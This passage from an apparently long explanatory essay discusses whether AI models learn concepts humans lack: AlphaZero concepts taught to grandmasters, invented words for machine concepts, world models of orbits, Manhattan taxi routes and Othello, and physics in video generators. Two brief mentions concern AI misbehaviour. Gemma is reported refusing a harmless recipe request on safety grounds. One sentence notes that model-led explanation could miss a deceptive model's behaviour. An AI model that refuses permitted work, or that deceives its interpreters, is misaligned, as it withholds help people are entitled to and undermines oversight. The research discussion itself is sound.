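The success on the OPTIMA cohort is some evidence against a confound, because a confound would have to produce the same difference between patients and controls in both cohorts. The researchers also tested their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.51, interval 0.41 to 0.62). They take this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's rather than to neurodegeneration in general. The Parkinson's result is weaker evidence against a confound, since a quirk in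 how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would also be absent from the Parkinson's data.

### Commercial interests and later work

Both companies benefit if the finding is important. Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire and wants regulatory approval for its biomarkers, and GEN reports that Pleiades is already part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. Goodfire sells the kind of analysis that produced the result. In its research post, Goodfire describes the work as an early proof of concept and acknowledges the small sample. It is less cautious on its *Life Sciences* marketing page, where it calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

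In its customer account, Goodfire says that experimental validation is under way and promises a publication. The abstract of a later paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026), covers genome annotation and cell-free DNA but does not mention Alzheimer's. No independent replication or detailed criticism of the fragment-length result seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A convincing replication would fix the 11 measurements and their weights in advance, then apply them to several hundred new people whose blood was drawn and processed the same way regardless of diagnosis.

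## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns by reinforcement learning. It plays against itself and is rewarded for winning, so it is not a generative model, which is trained to reproduce data. It is relevant here because researchers used it for the most direct test so far of whether a machine concept lies outside human knowledge and whether people can learn it. Chess suits such a test because centuries of recorded games and analysis show fairly well what people know, and players can judge a new idea by whether it helps them win.

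### Concepts that only the machine has

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. *PNAS* published a revised version in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The researchers treat human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as overlapping sets, each containing concepts and the abilities those concepts support. Both people and the machine have what is in the overlap, M∩H. The researchers wanted to find M−H ("M minus H"), which only the machine has. Their example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss the idea behind it.

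AlphaZero's chess concepts overlap heavily with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never trained on a human game. The overlap may shrink deeper in a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in its deeper layers. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. A more ordinary explanation is that the network has already used the human concept to choose a move by that stage, so the concept no longer has to be kept in a readable form.

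The boundaries of the two sets are also unclear. Schut and colleagues count a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge as part of M−H, so a plan can qualify even if it combines ideas that every strong player knows.

### Finding a concept without a label

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search. The network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and records how often it visited each one and how good the result looked. This record contains a preferred line of play and many weaker ones.

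Schut and colleagues used this record in place of human labels. If AlphaZero chose one line over another for a reason, some property should be more present along the chosen line. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations of one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point of a weaker line. The researchers looked for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T.$$

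The norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, so minimising it favours a vector that relies on few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as printed, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring the left side to exceed the right by some margin.

Suppose the layer had only two neurons, with activations (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the weaker one, and the required margin was 1. Both $v = (0.5, 0)$ and $v = (0, -1)$ would satisfy the constraint. The optimisation would return (0.5, 0), because the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The real layers had up to 16,384 neurons, and the researchers compared the chosen line with several weaker ones that branched off at different moves. Each comparison adds constraints, which makes it less likely that $v$ mixes unrelated properties. When a plan works by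 preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

This problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best one overall. But a solution for one position may apply only to that position, or may be a concept that people already have. The researchers reduced the second risk by starting from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the weaker. AlphaZero presumably learned the difference between them late in its training.

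### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's chosen line satisfies the same constraints. Their student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

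After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students reached a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Because a stronger teacher might improve a student with any positions, the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept than those trained on prototypes, and they also improved less on random positions. The second result is odd if the prototypes teach only one idea, so they may be more instructive positions in general.

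The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from $k$ human directions $u_i^h$, and separately from $k$ AlphaZero directions $u_i^a$. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

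$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2.$$

A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

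The novelty test is the less convincing of the two. The researchers found the concept vectors in AlphaZero's own games, so we would expect directions from those games to fit them somewhat better even if people knew the concepts well. The score also depends on what grandmasters played, so a plan they had often considered and rejected could look new. In a separate comparison of one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and positions from human games spanned 7,857. This is some evidence that the games differ, but it doesn't show that the extra 5 percent contains ideas a person would find new, because dimensions are not the same as concepts.

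### Four grandmasters

The participants were all current or former world champions, though some held the title in blitz (fast chess) or women's chess. In the first phase, each player tried to solve puzzles made from the prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

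| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25 percent of the puzzles before teaching and 47 percent afterwards. The low first score is decent evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar to some of the best players in the world, or at least hard for them to find.

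One puzzle shows what was difficult. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack an exposed king, and most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but according to AlphaZero's analysis, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

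In another puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to chase it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the position around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out better. Without the pawn move, that sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

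The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a move as useful but "not natural". They found the puzzles very complicated, and thought one idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. Their comments suggest that they knew the individual techniques, since every grandmaster knows about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material, but would not have combined them this way in these positions.

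### How much the scores show

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept that needs a larger sample. Their reported statistics make the result look firmer than it is. They give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did worse on 2 and stayed level on 3, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The smallest standard error possible with these whole-puzzle changes is about 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one. The evidence is weaker if we count only the direction of each change, because a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 would occur about 11 percent of the time if teaching had no effect.

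The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. By the third phase, the players had practiced the format and seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, so they could have learned that the answer tends to be a quiet, counterintuitive move. This would raise their scores on any puzzles of this type, whether or not they had learned a particular concept. The researchers acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for such moves, but argue that top players already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. That is plausible, but the players' low scores at the start suggest that they often missed such moves.

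The researchers did include a control when they taught networks, and networks trained on one concept also got better at random positions. The same could easily have happened with people. Giving each player some third-phase puzzles from concepts they had not studied would test for this without recruiting more players. If they improved just as much on those puzzles, they had learned something about AlphaZero's style rather than the concepts.

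Even if the gains are real, the players may not have grasped the concepts as AlphaZero represents them. The researchers find it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They drew a graph linking that concept to known ones such as space (how much of the board a side controls), but the graph gives only a rough idea of its meaning. The study also did not test prediction, because the players did not have to say which positions a concept applied to. The concepts fit two of the four senses of "cannot predict", "unanticipated" and "unnamed", fairly well, and the study gives moderate evidence that people can learn at least some of them.

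The study does not estimate how many concepts people could not learn. The teachability filter had already removed nearly all the candidate concepts, including any too irregular for a student network to learn, and the search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction. Scores fell on two concepts, but with four puzzles in each phase the drops could easily be chance, so these are not good examples of unteachable concepts.

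The AlphaZero in this study plays only chess. If it has concepts that the best players lack, then even an extremely narrow system can have such concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example because they had no words for what they had found. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing such words. They argue that a word for a machine concept should be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, while a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. The new word should also combine with ordinary language, so that people can ask for more or less of the concept, or for the concept together with something else.

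As with the word that made Gemma write one-sentence answers, they add a new word $w$ to a language model's vocabulary and train only its internal code, the embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that contains the new word, $y_c$ is a response that shows the concept and $y_r$ is one that does not. The loss $L$ falls as the model becomes more likely to produce $y_c$ relative to $y_r$. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its behaviour is unchanged on prompts without the word.

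Two of their experiments taught Gemma new words for human concepts. The original model never met a requested minimum of 400 words, but it often did when given one of these words. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20 percent of the time. Another new word, which stood for variety, made its guesses much more varied.

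The third experiment passed a concept from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma answer each request several times and score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores. The word stands for whatever Gemma rates as good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused on safety grounds. Its lowest-scored answers had often been refusals. So the word worked with "not", although the training had never paired them. But the difference in scores was small, with Gemma giving the "good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

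These experiments measured what Gemma wrote and didn't test whether anyone learned from it. People can use a word for a machine concept before they understand the concept, which helps with experiments but doesn't guarantee that they will come to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and say that a successful new word must refer to something just beyond what people already understand.

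They also consider the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts without any such effort. They reply that the gap should widen as machines become superhuman, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what those machines can do. This doesn't seem to follow, because a machine can outperform people by calculating further or more accurately with the same concepts. Schut and colleagues set that possibility aside when they defined superhuman knowledge.

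### Letting the model teach

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions but could not ask why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see how AlphaZero responds. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim and colleagues go further and propose that a language model should act as the teacher. They call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative in explaining over a conversation of many turns and keeps track of what the learner knows and has misunderstood. Meanwhile, the learner comes to understand better how the model works.

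In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept with the placeholder name "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answers questions. This could correct a weakness of the AlphaZero study, which gave players the same kind of material regardless of what they had failed to understand.

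It would also make the results harder to interpret, because each learner would have a different conversation. If two people learned different amounts, the cause could be their abilities or their lessons. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in learners for some of the testing, but they still want to measure whether people get better at a real task. They also concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They suggest questioning a model while altering its internal components, then comparing its explanations with the effects of the alterations. This check would also be useful for honest models, which may explain a concept fluently but wrongly. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unknown whether such teaching would work better than a plain set of worked examples.

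### An equivalent test for an image generator

The goal of winning gave the chess study correct answers that were also worth learning, because a player who finds AlphaZero's move has found a strong move. Researchers can also test whether people have learned a generator's feature by showing them a new photograph, asking where the feature is active and comparing their answers with the activations. But a person who answers correctly has learned a fact about the network, which may have no use outside it.

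An image model has no game to win, so one substitute test is to remove the feature and measure how much worse the model gets at reproducing new images. This would show that the model relies on the feature. To test whether the feature is useful to people, researchers would need images with an independently verifiable outcome, such as medical scans of patients whose diagnosis a biopsy later confirmed. If it is useful, people who had learned the feature should diagnose the scans more accurately than people who had not.

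Novelty would also be harder to establish, because no archive records what people notice in pictures the way game collections record what they play. Captions and database labels leave out most of it. Before any teaching, researchers could ask experts to describe the differences between images with and without the feature, then check whether any description predicts the feature on new images. The yes-or-no ratings of GAN directions could not have shown whether people could already describe a feature this well. Recruiting would be easier than in chess, since participants need not be world champions and a study could include hundreds of them.

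A method called DIFFusion has tried part of this design, according to a review summary in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted peer review. DIFFusion uses a diffusion model to teach people visual differences that are hard to put into words. It starts from a real picture of one class, such as one kind of butterfly, and represents it with an embedding $e$ from an image-recognition network. It then shifts the embedding toward another class,

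$$e' = e + \omega\,(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average embedding of a class and $\omega$ sets the size of the shift. The diffusion model draws the result while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible, so the learner can see what the same butterfly would look like as the other kind.

The user study covered butterflies and black holes, with three groups of ten people for each. One group trained on ordinary unpaired images, a second on transitions from the best competing method, and the third on DIFFusion's transitions. The DIFFusion group classified new images substantially better than the other two, and the differences were statistically significant. The groups were small, but the grandmaster study had no such comparison between groups.

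However, DIFFusion taught classes that people had already defined, and it needed their labels to compute the shift. To test an unnamed feature, researchers could replace the class difference with the feature's direction and generate pairs of pictures that differ only in that feature. One group would study these pairs, and a control group would study pairs made with a random direction. Both groups would then predict where the unnamed feature is active in unedited photographs. If they scored the same, a third group could study the same kind of pairs for a familiar feature and be tested on that feature, to check whether the lessons can teach anything at all.

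## Accurate prediction without the expected law

AlphaZero's playing strength was a good reason to think its unfamiliar ideas were worth learning. Accurate prediction is a weaker reason to trust an unfamiliar variable in a generative model, because the variable may work only on data like the training data. Researchers can check this by training models on small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as planets in orbit, a city's streets or a board game. A model's internal representation of such a world and its rules is often called a world model.

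### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to many other problems.

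Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn the gravitational force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model predicted which bin a planet would be in next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would not move.

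To find out whether the model relied on Newton's mechanics, they developed the inductive bias probe, which examines what a model infers from very little data. A physicist who sees a few numbers attached to orbits will probably look for a rule based on masses, positions and velocities. If the model has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should favour such rules too. The probe has four steps:

1. The researchers define the state $\phi(x)$ of each input $x$. For an orbit, this is the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses.
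2. They create 100 small datasets. In each one, the number to predict is a different simple function of the state.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, which means continuing its training there. All 100 copies then make predictions for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, they calculate how much the predictions differ on average:

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2,$$

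where $\hat m_D$ is the copy that trained on dataset $D$. The difference should be small when $x_i$ and $x_j$ have similar states and large when they do not. As a standard, the researchers use a simple model that receives the true state. The orbit model compared poorly with it, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to output the force directly. Given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. To find a short formula that fit its predictions, they ran a computer search called symbolic regression on five random samples of 1,000 predictions each.

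| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1 m_2/r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The search could find the right answer, since it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers replaced the model with a simple method that looks up the training examples with the most similar true states.

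Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. It seems more likely that the model followed no simple law. The samples came at random from the same pool, so a formula that fitted one of them well should have fitted the others. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the data follow none, so the nested cosines are plausibly the result of fitting noise and not evidence of unfamiliar physics.

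### Does the law appear under other conditions?

Two replies from 2026 disagree about what went wrong. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values and an average error of 24.5 percent. For the fully fine-tuned model, the correlation was 0.05 and the error 81.5 percent. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the model's layers had made the force easier to extract linearly.

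They blame the damage on narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning made speed and distance harder to read from the activations but left mass readable. The narrow data could explain the poor results for our own solar system, but it is a less convincing explanation for the strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on systems whose stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass.

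The probe did not recover Newton's law exactly either. Symbolic regression on its output gave $1/r^2$ plus a leftover function of distance and mass. An error of about a quarter is also large for a law of physics. The original model may have contained rough information about the force but not used it when learning new tasks, in which case both studies would be right about what they measured. Internò and colleagues show that fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. On a simulated supernova that their models predicted badly, fine-tuning raised the correlation for energy from about 0.2 to 0.71, apparently because the models learned the answer during the test.

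Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the model's design. Dividing space into 7,000 bins gives neighbouring positions unrelated codes at the start of training, so the model has to learn which bins are next to each other. The released orbit model had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the codes had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

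They trained new transformers on simpler orbits around a fixed sun, using continuous coordinates. At first, small prediction errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use, and probed it for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Earlier positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
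|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the force does become precisely readable, but only in a network that can use no more than two positions. A short calculation shows why. For a small time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The terms $2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1}$ continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration $\vec a_t$, which is proportional to the force, bends the path. A network given only two positions has to compute this bend, but one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

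The equation also makes part of the result less impressive. The horizontal and vertical components of the force are approximately a linear combination of three successive positions, so a linear probe could read them from any layer that keeps the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next. The strength of the force is not a linear combination of positions, so the probe's success in reading it is better evidence.

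The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's variables over Newton's. The original training data did not favour learning the force either, because Vafa and colleagues had left out the planets' pull on one another, which made every orbit an exact ellipse. Simulations in which heavy planets disturb each other's orbits would have been a better test, because an ellipse would not be enough to predict those orbits.

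Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that learned the force would also generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but their experiments do not test this. They limited the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two, and they knew to probe for a force. They acknowledge that an automated physicist would need some way to find the law without being told what to look for. The ellipse is a good example of a variable that was unexpected but already familiar, since the researchers were looking for Newton's force and found the orbital shape that Kepler had described.

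### A street map that breaks down on detours

An earlier study from the same group, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap between prediction and understanding. The researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west. The models never received the researchers' map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from the shortest routes between two points, and others from random walks.

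All the models did well on ordinary tests. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100 percent of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. But legal moves can be easy to predict without any map. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

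They therefore tested whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect model would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Adding errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a much cleaner map, so occasional errors did not explain these streets.

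To see whether this mattered in practice, they forced detours on the models. At every turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows the share of trips that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
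| 75% | 0% | 74% |

With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn and about 40 turns per trip, only a third of trips would include any detour, yet nearly a third of trips failed. So a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most routes. The random-walk model was far more robust, presumably because its training had included many indirect routes.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found a much more accurate map than its routes had suggested. For each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection. In 200 test scenes, the model's next move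 suited the new position 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they used the direction for a random intersection.

They trace the model's mistakes to superposition. The directions for thousands of intersections share a space in which 244 dimensions hold 90 percent of the variance, so these directions overlap. Late in a long trip, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens. The direction for another intersection can then become the most active and lead to an illegal turn. Strengthening the true signal raised the share of trips without illegal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

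This is strong evidence that an accurate internal map can produce routes that seem to imply an incoherent one. But it does not show that the models trained on realistic routes have accurate maps. The model trained on shortest routes was excellent at its training task but had not learned most of the map. By the same standard of 90 percent accuracy, the researchers could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in that model.

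### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known positive case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model receives only the names of the squares played, so it has to work out the flips from the order of the moves.

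According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers at first used nonlinear probes to read the board reliably from the activations, which suggested a complicated representation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler one. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so its representation switches with every move and no single direction corresponds to "black". Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" were nearly perfectly accurate in the deeper layers, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports.

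Interventions confirmed that the model uses this representation. When researchers shifted an empty square's activations toward "mine", the model changed its predicted moves to match the altered board. The "mine" and "yours" code was unexpected, but anyone who plays the game can easily understand it. The finding also supports the opacity reading, because the representation looked complicated only while researchers were probing for the wrong variable.

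Later tests qualify this success. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello models on detours. The two had scored about equally on ordinary tests. With detours, the model trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly legal games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. As with the taxi routes, the less realistic data produced the better world model.

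In the orbit paper, they applied the inductive bias probe to Othello. Here the fine-tuning datasets assign a random 0 or 1 to every board. The probe gives two scores, which are rescaled versions of

$$P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{same board})$$

and

$$1 - P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{different boards}).$$

A perfect model scores 1 on both. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these scores, learning to predict moves did not help the model use the board in new tasks, and may have made it worse at doing so.

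Other results in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned both transformers to say which player had more discs. The one that had learned to predict moves was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other. The paper states that networks with better probe scores transferred better to tasks like this, and it reports three correlations between probe score and accuracy, ranging from 0.48 to 0.96. But it omits their signs, and recalculating them from its tables shows that all three are negative. This makes a low probe score weak evidence that Othello-GPT lacks an internal model of the board. It does not show that the probe measures the opposite of what its inventors intended, because much of the negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme score.

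### When an unexpected variable is a shortcut

If the Othello models did not fully rely on the board, they may have relied partly on which moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models were more likely to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This shortcut makes sense for a network that only has to predict legal moves, because it can ignore any disc that does not affect them.

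Beckmann and colleagues found similar groups in the taxi model. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions, forming 104 groups. A researcher who hadn't thought of legal turns might find one of these groups mysterious, since its intersections are scattered all over Manhattan. It has no common name, and few people would have listed it in advance. But anyone with the right description and a street map could predict where it is active.

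These groups formed early in training, before the model could tell individual intersections apart. They remained useful afterwards because confusing two intersections does less harm when both allow the same turns. So a shortcut can be a step toward a more complete map, and finding one does not show that the model lacks such a map.

Other shortcuts may be much harder to understand. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2024 which concluded that an Othello model computes with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules instead of one coherent procedure. Suppose one such rule applies only to an odd collection of positions that happened to be common in training. People might study examples for weeks and still fail to predict where it would be active next. By the prediction test alone, the rule would look like an abstraction beyond human understanding, even though it is narrow. The objection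 that protein models store patterns of co-evolution instead of learning physics raises the same possibility.

Removing a feature and measuring how much the predictions worsen will not distinguish these cases if the test data resemble the training data, because a model can rely heavily on a shortcut on such data. Researchers need to change the conditions in a way that would break a shortcut but not a general rule, as the detours did.

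### Physics in video generators

Large video generators are difficult to test this way because outsiders rarely know what is in their training data. Veo 3 rotated objects and solved mazes zero-shot, and according to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), it can also show a basketball bouncing down a flight of stairs in a way that respects gravity. But bouncing balls are common in videos, so the model may have learned how they usually look without learning anything that would apply to an unusual case. The prompt can also supply the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt described it falling.

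Several benchmarks now grade the physics of generated videos. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys. It checks, for example, that objects do not float, pass through one another or start moving without a force. A video that avoids these visible mistakes can get full marks even if a ball in it falls at slightly the wrong speed.

*K2V* (2026) describes Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark that gives a model the first frame of a real video and a caption, then compares the video it generates with the real one. Because the same experiment never unfolds exactly the same way twice, the benchmark has two recordings of each setup and counts only the error beyond the difference between them. Higher scores are better. In the results *K2V* reports, Grok Imagine Video was seventh with 34.8 and P-Video was 17th with 25.3. These scores help compare models, but they cannot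 show whether the better ones have learned a law or have just seen more videos of similar events.

The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws. The orbit experiments give reason for caution about this conclusion, since a model can contain a rough version of a physical quantity without using it consistently. Researchers would learn more by training a video model on simulated balls with a known range of speeds, giving the fast balls a different colour, and then testing it on fast balls in the slow balls' colour. If the balls slowed down in the generated video, the model would have been using colour as a shortcut for speed, and a feature that seemed to represent motion might actually represent colour.

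## Generality or opacity: the arguments

A video model that used colour as a stand-in for speed would contain a variable its makers had not expected, and the surprise would be a sign of a narrow model. Anyone who takes surprising variables as evidence of generality therefore needs an argument for the connection. It could go like this:

1. The model formed a variable that nobody labelled for it.
2. The variable is useful for tasks outside the model's training.
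3. People had not foreseen the variable.
4. So the model is becoming more general.

Vision Banana suggests that depth fits the first two premises, but people did foresee that models would learn it. The argument as written therefore excludes one of the best cases of transfer, which is a reason to suspect that the claim about foresight adds little to the argument.

### What surprise adds to transfer

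Suppose two labs train identical copies of a generator, and only one lab predicts, before looking inside, that the model will have a direction that removes the background. Finding that direction will surprise only the other lab. Since the two copies have the same weights and would do equally well on every task, surprise cannot be part of what makes a model general.

It could still be evidence of generality. Let $G$ mean that the model is general, $N$ that it is narrow, $T$ that the variable transfers to new tasks and $S$ that it surprised people. By Bayes' theorem,

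$$\frac{P(G \mid S,T)}{P(N \mid S,T)} = \frac{P(S \mid G,T)}{P(S \mid N,T)} \times \frac{P(G \mid T)}{P(N \mid T)}.$$

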